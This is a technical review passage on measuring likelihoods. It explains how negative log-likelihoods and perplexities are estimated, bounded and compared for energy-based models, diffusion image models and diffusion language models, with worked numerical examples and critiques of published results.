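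One constant, the same for all images and noise levels, is still missing. Guth and colleagues determine it using the highest noise variance, 1,000 for pixels between 0 and 1. At that variance, the noisy images are almost exactly Gaussian, with a known entropy of (d/2) ln(2πe × 1,000). They shift U so that its average at this noise level equals that entropy.

The Gaussian approximation causes almost no error. A pixel between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the true entropy of the noisy images is at most 0.0002 bits per dimension above the Gaussian value. The greater risk is that the constant drifts as the noise variance t falls from 10³ to 10⁻⁹, the lowest level in training. This range spans nearly 28 factors of e, and at high noise U changes by about 0.5 nats per dimension over each factor. A steady drift of 0.0013 nats per dimension per factor, or about 0.25% of the high-noise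 rate, would make the final NLL wrong by 0.05 bits per dimension.

Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend the method to noise correlated between pixels. Their second loss uses the derivative with respect to the noise covariance, and they also fix the constant at high noise.

### An estimate of the entropy

Guth and colleagues say that an NLL from an approximately normalised model can be interpreted only as an estimate of the entropy of the data. The formula for the reported number supports this, because the number equals the entropy if the energies are exactly right wherever there are data, even if they are wrong elsewhere. They can be wrong elsewhere because both losses train the network only where noisy data occur.

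For example, suppose a model of the four-symbol source gives A, B, C and D their true probabilities as scores, but also allows a fifth symbol that never occurs and gives it a score of 1. The average energy on test data is 1.75 bits, exactly the entropy. But the scores sum to 2, so the normalised model gives half of its probability to the fifth symbol and its NLL is 2.75 bits. Reporting the average energy as the model's NLL would therefore understate it by 1 bit.

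The energies can also be too high or too low on the data themselves, so the reported number is not a bound on the entropy. Guth and colleagues do not guarantee that a small training loss means accurate energies. They conjecture that a small loss would limit how much the error varies over noisy data, but say this would still be weaker than a limit on the KL divergence. They also say their model may not be exactly normalised.

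### Agreement between two networks

Guth and colleagues also checked whether the energies depend on which images the network was trained on. They trained two networks on separate sets of N images and compared the log-probabilities that each gave to all 2N images. These differed widely when N was small and nearly matched when N was 100,000, though the most probable images needed the most data to match. Guth and colleagues estimated the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, which is 0.03 bits per dimension, or more than 100 bits per image.

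The result shows that the energies hardly change with a different sample of training images (low variance), but it doesn't show that they are correct. The two networks have the same architecture, losses, noise range and method of fixing the constant, so any error from these would affect both equally and cancel in the comparison. If Z were 2^614 for both networks, their energies could match exactly while both NLLs were 0.05 bits per dimension too low.

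The test can detect some failures. Two networks with different random starting weights would disagree if the relative energies of separate clusters depended on those weights, as they did with the first loss alone.

Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both networks could be biased, but they take the low NLL on test images as a sign that the bias is small. This argument is weak, because a Z above 1 also lowers the reported NLL. Measuring the bias directly requires a known density. In the mixture of two Gaussians, dual score matching recovered the true energy, but this was an easy test because the network's formula already had the form of the true energy and the network had to learn only four functions of the noise level.

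### A harder test with a known density

Yu and colleagues tested several methods on the artificial distribution of 100 MNIST digits with added noise, which has 784 dimensions and a lowest possible average score of about −688 nats. Their own method, spatiotemporal noise-contrastive estimation, trains a classifier to distinguish a noisy image from an altered version of it at another noise level. The best classifier depends on the difference between the two images' energies, so the network learns how energy changes with both the image and the noise level.

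The method's accuracy depends on how it alters the images. One version adds a random step to the image, which often produces something unlike any real noisy image. With infinitely small random steps, the method becomes dual score matching. Another version, stNCE-s, adds noise to reach a higher noise level and uses the network's own gradients to remove noise to reach a lower one, which keeps the altered images closer to the data. Yu and colleagues prove that the method converges to the right density if the rule for altering images is fixed, but their proof doesn't cover stNCE-s, whose rule changes during training.

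They measured the squared difference between the true and learned log-densities in two ways, first with each method's own constant and then with a separate estimate of Z. The table converts these to root-mean-square errors in nats. The last column is the NLL with the separate estimate of Z.

| Method | Error, own constant | Error, separate constant | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising score matching (first loss only) | 3,620 | 167 | −535.5 |
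| Classifier, noise level changes | 485 | 84 | −606.8 |
| Classifier, both change, random steps | 146 | 38 | −652.4 |
| stNCE-s | 11 | 8 | −681.0 |
| Dual score matching | 6.5 | 5.1 | −684.0 |

Dual score matching did best among the methods that don't need the true gradients, with an error of 6.5 nats, or about 0.012 bits per dimension. That is about as small as the differences that papers report. The classifier that varied only the noise level was off by 485 nats, or 0.89 bits per dimension, and most of that error was in the constant. Denoising score matching leaves a separate constant undetermined at every noise level, so its error of 3,620 nats is weak evidence about the shape of the density it learned.

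Yu and colleagues also traced paths from one digit to another. For a classifier that changed only the image, 57% of the steps went through regions with almost no data, compared with 1.2% for stNCE-s. The classifier's errors in those regions were nearly five times as large as elsewhere.

The NLLs in the last column may still be too low. To estimate Z, Yu and colleagues drew samples x from the true distribution p and averaged exp(−E(x))/p(x). The logarithm of such an estimate is too low on average. The samples also rarely fall where p is almost zero, so the estimate could miss a large amount of probability that the model wrongly puts there, as it does on the fifth symbol.

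On real images the true density is unknown, and Yu and colleagues didn't correct the constant with AIS because its estimates varied too much, so a low score could reflect either a good fit or a Z above 1. On MNIST, they chose the settings with the lowest reported NLL on validation images. This is normal practice for an exact NLL, but for an estimate it also favours settings with a larger Z. Their ImageNet64 score of 2.94, compared with 3.36 for dual score matching, comes from stNCE-s with an additional denoising loss. They didn't include this combination in the 784-dimensional test.

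### Training a normalised model as if it were unnormalised

Another check uses a model whose normalising constant, Z, is known. In *No MCMC for Me*, Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020) trained a flow called NICE on MNIST with methods designed for energy-based models, then computed its exact NLL. A flow always has Z = 1, so the differences in NLL between training methods are differences in KL divergence.

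Their own method, VERA, uses a second network that generates samples. For any distribution g,

log Z ≥ entropy of g − average energy of samples from g,

with equality only if g matches the model. The generator is never perfect, so this puts log Z too low and makes the NLL look too good, as AIS does on average. Grathwohl and colleagues wanted to know whether the bound was tight enough for training.

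| Training method | Exact NLL, in nats |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 791 |
| VERA | 1,138 |
| Sliced score matching | 2,039 |
| Persistent contrastive divergence | 4,207 |
| Denoising score matching | 4,363 |

VERA did better than every other method that doesn't need a normalised model, including two score-matching methods whose results come from an earlier paper, but it was 347 nats (0.64 bits per dimension) worse than maximum likelihood. Persistent contrastive divergence, which trains on approximate samples from a Markov chain, was 6.3 bits per dimension worse than maximum likelihood. Its Markov chain samples looked like digits, but exact samples from the trained flow did not. Good-looking samples from a Markov chain are therefore poor evidence that an energy-based model has a good likelihood.

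These results measure how well each method trains a density, but not how accurately anyone can estimate Z, because the exact scores didn't require an estimate. To test that, a researcher could treat the trained flow as an energy-based model, estimate its Z by sampling and compare the estimate with 1.

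## Diffusion models: one network, several likelihoods

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Training adds Gaussian noise of variance t to every value of an image x to get a noisy image y, and trains a network to guess x from y and t. The variance t ranges from near zero to a value T so large that hardly anything of the image remains. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and uses the network's guesses to lower the noise level a little at a time.

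The network does not output a probability, so researchers have to derive one from its predictions. Guth and colleagues review three ways of doing this, which can give different values for the same network and image.

### Two samplers, two models

Write x̂(y, t) for the network's guess. The samplers use it in the form

s(y, t) = (x̂(y, t) − y)/t,

which is known as the score. If the network is perfect, the score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, so it points towards more probable images.

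To lower the noise variance by a small amount δ, a stochastic sampler moves the image by δ × s and then adds fresh noise of variance δ. A deterministic sampler moves the image by ½δ × s and adds no noise. With very small steps, it follows a differential equation called the probability-flow equation.

Both samplers produce the data distribution if the network is perfect, but otherwise they generally produce different distributions. One diffusion network therefore defines two models, each with its own negative log-likelihood.

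### The bound from denoising errors

The stochastic sampler is a latent-variable model whose hidden variables are the noisy images. Its encoder only adds noise, so there is no encoder network to train. The evidence lower bound then turns into a sum of denoising errors over all noise levels. For large T,

−ln q(x) ≤ (d/2) ln(2πeT) − ∫₀ᵀ [td − E‖x − x̂(y, t)‖²]/(2t²) dt,

where d is the number of values in the image and E averages over the added noise. The first term is the differential entropy of pure noise of variance T. The bracket compares the network's squared error with td, which is the error of a useless network that returns y unchanged. The more the network improves on that, the lower the bound.

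With the best possible denoiser, the right-hand side averages to the entropy of the data. For any other denoiser,

average bound = entropy + ∫₀ᵀ (excess squared error)/(2t²) dt,

where the excess is measured against the best denoiser. Because of the t² in the denominator, a given excess matters far more at low noise than at high noise.

This bound describes the stochastic sampler. Computing it takes many network evaluations because it averages over noise levels and over random noise at each level. Guth and colleagues put the time for 50,000 ImageNet64 images at more than 3 hours 20 minutes on one graphics card, even with only 100 noise levels and 10 noise samples at each. Their energy network, which outputs a log-probability directly, took 12 seconds.

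### The likelihood of the deterministic flow

The deterministic sampler is an invertible map from noise to images, so it is a flow, and the change-of-variables formula applies. To score an image, a program runs the equation from the image x towards noise, ending at a point x_T, and computes

−ln q(x) = ‖x_T‖²/(2T) + (d/2) ln(2πT) + ½ ∫₀ᵀ div s(x_t, t) dt.

The first two terms measure how likely the end point is under the noise distribution. The divergence, div s, is the sum of the derivatives of each component of s with respect to the matching pixel value, and its integral measures how much the flow stretches space along the way. In practice the result has two sources of error, although papers often describe it as exact because the formula is an equality.

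One is the divergence, which takes roughly one backward pass through the network per dimension to compute exactly, or 12,288 passes at every step for a 64 × 64 colour image. Researchers instead use Hutchinson's trace estimator, which draws a random vector ε of +1s and −1s and computes εᵀJε, where J is the matrix of all the derivatives. For example, if the rows of J are (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, −2), the true divergence is −3, and the estimate is −2 or −4 with equal chance. The divergence enters the score without a logarithm, so these errors average to zero over many images. They are therefore less harmful than errors in a sampled normalising constant, whose logarithm is biased.

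The other is the solver, which replaces the smooth path with a finite number of steps. This error need not average out. Suppose the data are standard normal, the network is perfect and T is 99. The solver uses Euler's method, which treats the slope as constant within each step, and the steps are of equal size in ln(1 + t). The correct score is the entropy, 1.42 nats, but the computed score would be 1.39 with 100 steps and 1.23 with 10. Euler's method underestimates how far the path moves outwards, so the path ends too close to zero, where the noise density is higher. Practical solvers are much more accurate, but the example shows that a coarse solver can put the score from an "exact" likelihood below the entropy. Rerunning the calculation with more steps is a simple check for this error.

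### An estimate along one noising path

A cheaper method follows a single random path. The program starts at y₀ = x and adds noise in K small steps of variance δ₁, …, δ_K, which gives noisier and noisier images y₁, …, y_K. It then computes

‖y_K‖²/(2T) + (d/2) ln(2πT) + Σ [s(y_k, t_k) · (y_k − y_{k−1}) + ½ δ_k ‖s(y_k, t_k)‖²].

This takes one network evaluation per step and no derivatives. The score has to come from the noisier end of each step, because using the cleaner end would leave out the divergence and give the wrong average.

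Guth and colleagues credit the method to two recent papers. One of them, *Diffusion models as cartoonists!* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), shows that averaging the result over many paths from the same image recovers the upper bound. The result from a single path is therefore a random estimate of that bound. Both refer to the stochastic sampler, but the estimate for any one image can fall below the true NLL.

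Each path corresponds to one weight in the importance-weighted bound for variational autoencoders, and the formula gives the negative logarithm of that weight. Averaging the weights of several paths before taking the logarithm would therefore tighten this bound too.

### When the numbers agree

The three methods agree only if the network is consistent, meaning that its scores at all noise levels are those of a single density with different amounts of noise added. Adding noise blurs a density in a fixed way, so the density at low noise determines the density at every higher level. Guth and colleagues state this condition as satisfying the diffusion equation. Ordinary denoising training doesn't enforce it, because each noise level has its own loss and an imperfect network can make unrelated errors at different levels.

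A consistent network can still be wrong. Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the entropy is 1.419 nats. The best denoiser is y/(1 + t). A network that has learned the right denoiser for data of variance 4 would return 4y/(4 + t) instead. At t = 1 it multiplies y by 0.8 where the correct factor is 0.5, and its mean squared error is 0.68 where the best possible is 0.50. The excess error at noise level t is 9t²/[(4 + t)²(1 + t)], so the bound exceeds the entropy by

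½ ∫₀^∞ 9/[(4 + t)²(1 + t)] dt = ½ (ln 4 − ¾) = 0.318 nats.

The KL divergence from a normal distribution of variance 1 to one of variance 4 is ½(¼ − 1 + ln 4), which is also 0.318. The bound therefore equals the model's true NLL of 1.737. The deterministic flow and the path estimate also give 1.737. With very small steps and large T, every path from a given x gives the same value.

If the network uses the variance-4 denoiser below t = 1 and the correct one above it, no single density fits both halves. Both samplers reach t = 1 with the correct variance, 2. The deterministic flow then multiplies the variance by 4/5, which produces data of variance 1.6. The stochastic sampler instead multiplies each sample by 0.8 and adds noise of variance 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.64 × 2 + 0.8 = 2.08. The table also includes the reverse case.

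| Denoiser | Stochastic sampler, true NLL | Bound | Deterministic flow, true NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at all noise levels | 1.419 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| Variance 4 at all noise levels | 1.737 | 1.737 | 1.737 |
| Variance 4 below t = 1, correct above | 1.526 | 1.579 | 1.466 |
| Correct below t = 1, variance 4 above | 1.484 | 1.577 | 1.577 |

In the third row, the same network has three different scores. The bound is 0.053 nats above the stochastic sampler's NLL and 0.113 nats above the deterministic flow's. Another model with an exact NLL of 1.50 would rank above the stochastic sampler but below the deterministic flow, so a ranking has to specify the sampler.

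The fourth row shows that the deterministic flow isn't always the better model. In this row, the error arises at high noise. The deterministic flow carries it unchanged to the final image, while the fresh noise in the stochastic sampler removes part of it.

Inconsistency also makes the path estimates vary. In the third row, estimates for x = 1 average 1.579 with a standard deviation of 0.37 nats, and about 60% of them are below the true value of 1.526. If paths from the same image still give widely different estimates when the steps get smaller, that is a sign that the network is inconsistent.

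### The size of the differences

Guth and colleagues, citing *Information-theoretic diffusion* (Kong, Brekelmans and Ver Steeg, 2023), say that the choice of method can change the result for real images by up to 0.5 bits per dimension. That is as large as many of the gaps between rival methods in published tables. But they cite the same paper for a range of 0.1 to 0.5 bits from different ways of turning densities into probabilities for whole-number pixels. The two effects may overlap, so adding them would be a mistake, and 0.5 is best treated as a rough upper figure.

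A lower bound on the NLL would help measure the gap on a given network. Kodama and Hinczewski (2025), in *Thermodynamic Performance Limits for Score-Based Diffusion Models*, derived one from the rate at which the learned scores change the entropy of the noisy data. It held in every test on small synthetic problems, with five noise settings and ten runs each. But the formula requires the entropy of the data, which they knew only because they had made the data, so it can't show how loose a published upper bound is for photographs.

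### Training for likelihood

Early diffusion models gave each noise level a weight chosen for image quality, so their training loss was not a bound on the NLL. Song, Durkan and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, showed that one set of weights turns the loss into an upper bound. They also proved that the bound is tight when the network's scores are the true scores of a certain reverse-time process, which is the consistency condition again. The new weights improved likelihoods across several datasets and architectures but made the generated images slightly worse. Their best models scored 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.76 on ImageNet32, using learned noise to handle whole-number pixels.

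Before 2023, the best deterministic flows had reached 2.90 on CIFAR-10, which was worse than the 2.65 VDM had reached with the stochastic sampler's bound. Zheng and colleagues, who worked on the deterministic flow, thought it natural to expect the flow to score better, since its likelihood is exact rather than a bound.

A formula that Zheng and colleagues take from earlier work helps to explain this. Let p_t be the density of the noisy data and q_t the deterministic flow's own density at noise level t. Apart from a small term at the highest noise level, the flow's KL divergence is

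½ ∫ E[(s − ∇ log p_t) · (∇ log q_t − ∇ log p_t)] dt.

The formula for the bound's excess over the entropy has the same form, but with s in place of ∇ log q_t, which makes the product a square. Denoising training reduces this square, but it reliably reduces the flow's KL divergence only if s is close to ∇ log q_t, which again requires a consistent network. In the third row of the table, the formula for the flow's KL divergence gives 0.048 nats and the formula for the bound's excess gives 0.160.

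Zheng and colleagues added a final training stage with a loss that also controls the derivatives of the network's output. The score becomes unstable as the noise goes to zero, so in practice training starts at a small positive noise level. This Gaussian noise doesn't match the uniform noise used in scoring, so they switched to Gaussian noise for both, cut off at the edges of each brightness step. With all the changes they reached 2.56 on CIFAR-10, so the improvement from 2.90 combines a better model with a better match between training and scoring.

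### Importance sampling and the starting noise

In October 2025, Shen and colleagues reported 2.50 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.91 on ImageNet64 after 300,000 training steps, compared with up to 10 million for VDM. They call the ImageNet results state of the art. On CIFAR-10, their table lists a lower score, 2.35, for a cascaded diffusion model. They score images with what they call an information-theoretic bound, which consists of a constant of about 2.04 bits and an integral of denoising errors over the noise levels.

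They estimate the integral by importance sampling, which means drawing some noise levels more often than others and dividing each error by the probability of drawing its level. The division leaves the expected value unchanged, so in scoring this only reduces the random error. In training it gives less noisy updates, which can produce a better network in the same number of steps. On CIFAR-10 the score was 2.62 without importance sampling and 2.50 with it. (Importance weighting, which does tighten the bound, is a different technique despite the similar name.)

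The starting noise had a much larger effect. Shen and colleagues trained models with different noise schedules, in which the starting noise, the lowest level in the schedule, varied widely. The table shows the models' scores on CIFAR-10, computed with the same kind of importance sampling, and gives the starting noise as a standard deviation in brightness levels.

| Starting noise, in brightness levels | Reported NLL, bits per dimension |
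|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 3.51 |
| 0.02 | 3.04 |
| 0.17 | 2.78 |
| 1.7 | 2.50 |
| 4.6 | 2.47 |
| 14.5 | 2.32 |

The score improves every time the starting noise goes up. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the last setting violates their theory's assumption that the starting noise is very small. But the trend is already a problem at 1.7 brightness levels, the setting used for their main result. Noise of that size blurs neighbouring levels together, and a likelihood for whole-number pixels has to include the information needed to tell them apart.

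The standard bound does account for this, in a reconstruction term for recovering the exact pixels from the least noisy image. Shen and colleagues break down both bounds.

| CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | Start at 0.17 levels | Start at 1.7 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bound: denoising errors | 2.78 | 1.27 |
| Standard bound: reconstruction | 0.01 | 2.72 |
| Standard bound: total | 2.79 | 3.99 |
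| Information-theoretic bound: denoising errors | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Information-theoretic bound: constant | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Information-theoretic bound: total | 2.81 | 2.51 |

The two bounds nearly agree when there is little starting noise, but with more noise they move in opposite directions and differ by 1.48 bits. The networks seem to have been trained separately for each bound, so these are not two scores of the same network. Still, a difference in training is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

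Shen and colleagues blame the reconstruction term, which treats the pixels as independent given the noisy image. They argue that this assumption gets worse as the noise increases. The assumption does make the standard bound loose. Recovering each pixel separately from noise of 1.7 levels should take about 2.8 bits, the entropy of the noise, and 2.72 is close to that. A decoder that used neighbouring pixels would need fewer bits, but probably still about 1.5, judging by the drop in denoising errors from 2.78 to 1.27.

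The information-theoretic bound has no reconstruction term, and its integral starts at a higher noise level, so it covers a shorter range. The proof of the bound also drops a term that depends on the starting noise. This term is about 9.6 bits per dimension when the starting noise is 0.17 levels and 6.3 when it is 1.7 levels. Dropping it is valid for an upper bound on a density, but keeping it would have counteracted the benefit of starting at a higher noise level.

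The best evidence for the 2.50 is a compression test. Shen and colleagues report that a lossless coder built on their model needed 2.57 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and a real code length would be hard to dispute. But they used bits-back coding, whose expected length is the standard bound, and that bound was 3.99 at this starting noise. Their short description of the coder doesn't explain why the reported length is below the bound.

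The 2.50 and 2.91 therefore can't be reliably ranked against standard bounds such as VDM's 2.65. A fair comparison would score one trained network with both bounds and include the bits needed to recover the exact pixels. On CIFAR-10, the 2.78 result, which starts at 0.17 levels, is easier to compare with other papers because the two bounds nearly agree at that starting point. It is worse than VDM's result, but the model had far less training.

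It is also unclear which version of ImageNet32 Shen and colleagues used. They say they used the newer one, but the numbers of images they give are those of the older one.

### Models that generate in a few steps

All three methods add up many small contributions along a path, so they take hundreds of network evaluations or more. Many recent image generators use distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the sampler in a few large jumps. Generation is then fast, but there are no small steps along which to add up the divergence.

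*Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* addresses this by distilling the likelihood calculation together with the sampler, so that the network predicts the accumulated divergence as well as the jump. The resulting likelihood is an estimate, because the predicted divergence can be too high or too low and the implied densities need not integrate to 1. Researchers can check it by running the original flow with a fine solver on the same test images. However, this check gives the likelihood under the original sampler, and the few-step sampler may produce a slightly different distribution.

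## Language models: exact perplexities, bounds and generative perplexity

Text consists of discrete symbols, so a language model can assign it a probability without converting a density or adding noise. Published scores still differ in kind, because autoregressive models give exact values and most diffusion language models give upper bounds. Many papers also report generative perplexity, which measures something else despite the similar name.

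### Perplexity and the tokeniser

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Perplexity is 2 raised to the NLL in bits per token, or e raised to the NLL in nats per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as one that assigns equal probability to each of 20 tokens.

An autoregressive model's perplexity is exact, because the chain rule gives the probability of a text without approximation, as it does for an image.

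Tokenisers differ in how much text they pack into a token, however, and longer tokens are harder to predict. *zip2zip* (2025), which presents a tokeniser that adapts to its input, calls token-level perplexity unsuitable for comparing models with different tokenisers. The usual remedy is to divide by bytes instead of tokens, as *Byte Language Models* (2026) does:

bits per byte = log₂(perplexity) / (bytes per token).

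Suppose model A has a perplexity of 20 and averages 4.0 bytes per token, and model B has a perplexity of 16 and averages 3.2. A needs log₂(20)/4.0 = 1.08 bits per byte, and B needs log₂(16)/3.2 = 1.25. B has the lower perplexity but is the worse model, because it would need 16% more bits to compress the same text.

Bits per byte still depends on the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) quotes several papers that call the measure tokeniser-agnostic, and objects that untrained models with different tokenisers get different scores. For example, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens needs 15.6 bits per token, or 3.9 bits per byte at 4 bytes per token. One that spreads it evenly over the 256 possible bytes needs 8 bits per byte. Bits per byte is still a fair way to compare code lengths, but it ranks each tokeniser and network as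 a pair, so a better score may not be due to the network alone.

(There is also a small reporting error. A tokeniser could usually split the same text in several ways, and the model gives some probability to each. Papers normally score only the standard split, so strictly speaking their bits per byte is an upper bound.)

### Masked diffusion and the order of generation

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains the most common kind of diffusion language model. In training, a mask symbol replaces a random subset of the tokens, and a network learns to predict the missing ones. To generate text, the sampler starts with a mask at every position and fills in a few at a time.

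The partially masked texts are hidden variables, so the exact likelihood is generally intractable and papers report the negative ELBO:

−log q(x) ≤ average of (1/t) × [sum over masked tokens of −log q(token | visible tokens)].

The program draws the masking rate t uniformly between 0 and 1, then masks each token with probability t. Raising 2 to the power of this bound, in bits per token, gives an upper bound on the perplexity.

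*Set Diffusion* (2026) describes the same bound more simply. When a sampler fills one position at a time in a random order, the probability of a text is the average, over all orders, of the product of the network's predictions. The bound averages the logarithms of those products instead.

For example, take the two-token text "New York" and a network with these predictions:

| Order | First prediction | Second prediction | Product | Bits |
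|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New", then "York" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| "York", then "New" | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.32 |

The average probability is 0.25, so the exact NLL is 2.00 bits and the perplexity is 2.00. The average of the last column is 2.32 bits, which gives a perplexity of 2.24. (The formula with masking rates also gives 2.32 bits.) An autoregressive model with an exact perplexity of 2.10 would seem better than this model but would actually be worse.

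The gap exists because the network's predictions are inconsistent with each other. If they all came from one joint distribution, both orders would give the same product and the bound would be exact.

### Measured gaps

*TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for block models, which generate blocks of tokens from left to right but use a random order within each block. A block of four tokens has only 24 orders, few enough to average over all of them. On OpenWebText, a standard collection of web pages, the bound gave a perplexity of 21.36 and the exact value was 18.46. An autoregressive model scored 17.54, so it is still ahead, but about three-quarters of its lead under the bound came from the bound's looseness.

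Larger blocks have too many orders to list, so Ivanov and colleagues derived a bound from the other side. For any positive numbers a and b,

log a ≤ log b + (a − b)/b.

Here a is the unknown probability of the text and b is a guess at it. Sampling a few orders gives an unbiased estimate of a, and because the right-hand side contains a without a logarithm, the estimate of the bound is also unbiased. In the "New York" example, a guess of 0.2 shows that the NLL is at least 1.96 bits. The two bounds put the perplexity between 18.67 and 19.24 with blocks of 8 tokens, and between 18.47 and 19.30 with blocks of 16. The autoregressive model did better in every setting tested. According to the paper, the method will probably be hard to apply to models without blocks, because the probability of a long text is too small to guess well.

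All these figures assume that the sampler fills in one token at a time. Diffusion models are attractive because they can fill in several at once, which is faster, but the sampler then draws those tokens independently. When the same network filled all four positions of a block in one step, its exact perplexity was 97.78. A published perplexity may therefore apply to a much slower sampler than the one people use.

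Large diffusion models also tend not to fill in positions in random order. Many start with the positions where the network is most confident. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a deterministic rule makes the exact likelihood easy to compute. Only one order can produce a given text, so a program can replay the generation, reveal the true token at each step and add up the log-probabilities.

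On OpenWebText, this lowered the perplexity of MDLM, a widely used masked diffusion model, from a bound of 22.98 to an exact 21.86. For a block model with blocks of four, perplexity fell from a bound of 20.73 to an exact 19.73. These changes don't measure how loose the bound is, because the sampler changed too. Ivanov and colleagues' exact 18.46 seems to be for the same block network with random orders. If so, random orders fit the data better than the confidence rule does, which couldn't be seen from the bound.

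Small differences in NLL can correspond to large differences in training compute. An earlier study found that masked diffusion models need about 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. Turok and colleagues rescored the same networks using exact likelihoods for left-to-right generation. At the largest budget, the loss fell only from 2.897 to 2.825 nats per token, but the compute ratio fell from 15.9 to 9.4.

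### Bounds from different kinds of noise

Uniform-state diffusion corrupts text by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary instead of masking them, so the network must also identify which tokens are wrong. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, argue that bounds are unreliable for choosing between models with different hidden variables. The gap between a model's bound and its NLL depends on that model's posterior, and the gap usually cannot be computed.

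Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, agree that perplexities aren't comparable across diffusion families, but consider them meaningful within one. They estimated that matching an autoregressive model's perplexity takes about 14 times as much compute for MDLM with an improved training loss, 23 times for the uniform-state model Duo, and 32 times for the hybrid Eso-LM. Exact scoring lowered a compute ratio for masked models from 16 to 9, so the order of these three could partly reflect how loose each bound is.

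Gaps can also differ within a family, even when the models use the same formula. The gap depends on how inconsistent a network's predictions are with each other, which can vary between two masked models. A shared formula makes large differences in the gap less likely, but a small lead over another model in the same family remains uncertain.

Perplexity was also a poor predictor of task performance in this study. After fine-tuning, Duo solved 65.8% of the GSM8K school math problems, compared with 62.9% for the autoregressive model and 58.8% for MDLM.

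### Bounds that beat an exact value

The unknown gap doesn't matter when a diffusion model's bound is below the other model's exact value, as with DRAW on MNIST. Several recent papers report such results.

*Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) trains RMDM on OpenWebText and tests it on other collections. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports on LM1B, a collection of shuffled news sentences, and *BlockGen* (2026) reports on OpenWebText. *Beyond Masked and Unmasked* (2025) splits each token into several sub-tokens and masks them separately. The last row of the table shows its result next to the autoregressive score of 17.54 that both Turok et al. and Ivanov et al. list.

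| Test data | Autoregressive, exact | Diffusion model | Lower perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1B (trained on OpenWebText) | 51.25 | RMDM, ≤ 48.57 | diffusion |
| PubMed (trained on OpenWebText) | 49.01 | RMDM, ≤ 51.45 | undecided |
| LM1B | 22.83 | ARMD, 22.36 | diffusion |
| OpenWebText | 16.7 | BlockGen, ≤ 17.5 | undecided |
| OpenWebText | 17.54 | MDLM-Prime, ≤ 16.36 | diffusion, if the bound holds |

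In the two undecided cases, the diffusion models trail by about 0.05 nats per token, less than the 0.15 gap that Ivanov and colleagues measured for blocks of four. RMDM's lead on LM1B is an exception, since its results on the other four collections are above the autoregressive values, by up to 0.35 nats on WikiText.

The table in *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* mixes exact values and bounds without marking which are which. This doesn't affect the comparison for ARMD, since 22.36 is better than 22.83 in either case.

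MDLM-Prime's lead calls for more caution. *MDM-Prime-v2* (2026), a follow-up, describes approximating the variational bound for this type of model. If an approximation can fall below the true bound, MDLM-Prime's score of 16.36 does not guarantee a perplexity lower than 17.54.

At a larger scale, an autoregressive model still has a clear lead in one published comparison. Turok and colleagues report exact perplexities on WikiText of 14.50 for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and 7.94 for Llama 3, an autoregressive model of the same size. The two models were trained on different data and with different amounts of compute, so the difference isn't due to the method alone.

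A reported likelihood can also describe only one part of a system. *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding* (Draxler, Geyer and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that works both as an autoregressive encoder and as a decoder that produces several tokens at once. The paper's "near-autoregressive" NLL is the encoder's. It also applies to the system's output when the encoder checks every proposed token strictly, because the output then follows the encoder's distribution. It doesn't apply to the faster mode, which accepts any token to which the encoder assigns a high enough probability.

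### Generative perplexity

Because diffusion models lack exact likelihoods, many papers score their samples instead. To compute generative perplexity, researchers generate text with the model and measure its perplexity under another model, usually GPT-2 Large. Pynadath and colleagues split the result into two parts, much as the NLL on held-out text splits into the entropy of the data and a KL divergence:

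log of generative perplexity = entropy of the samples + KL divergence from the samples to the scoring model,

with every term measured per token. The entropy of the samples, unlike that of the data, belongs to the model under test. A model can therefore improve its generative perplexity by producing less varied text.

A poor generator can have a better generative perplexity than a perfect one, even when the scoring model is the true distribution. For the four-symbol source, that distribution has probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A generator that matches it perfectly has a KL divergence of zero and scores 1.75 bits per symbol, a generative perplexity of 3.36. A generator that only produces A has a KL divergence of 1 bit but scores 1 bit per symbol, a generative perplexity of 2.

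Held-out and generative perplexities are also on different scales. MDLM's held-out perplexity on OpenWebText is at most about 23, but *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) measured a generative perplexity of 110.5 for MDLM.

Turok and colleagues compared exact held-out perplexity and generative perplexity with the preferences of a language model judge. They tested three rules for choosing the order of generation on two models. The judge had a clear preference in 14 comparisons. Exact held-out perplexity gave the same result in all 14, and generative perplexity in 8. On the smaller model, generating several tokens at a time from left to right gave the most repetitive text, which had the best generative perplexity but was ranked worst by the judge.

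### Temperature and matched entropy

Lowering a language model's sampling temperature shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, which makes its output less varied. Pynadath and colleagues generated text with three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at three combinations of temperatures. The rankings by generative perplexity were entirely different for each combination, even though the trained models were the same.

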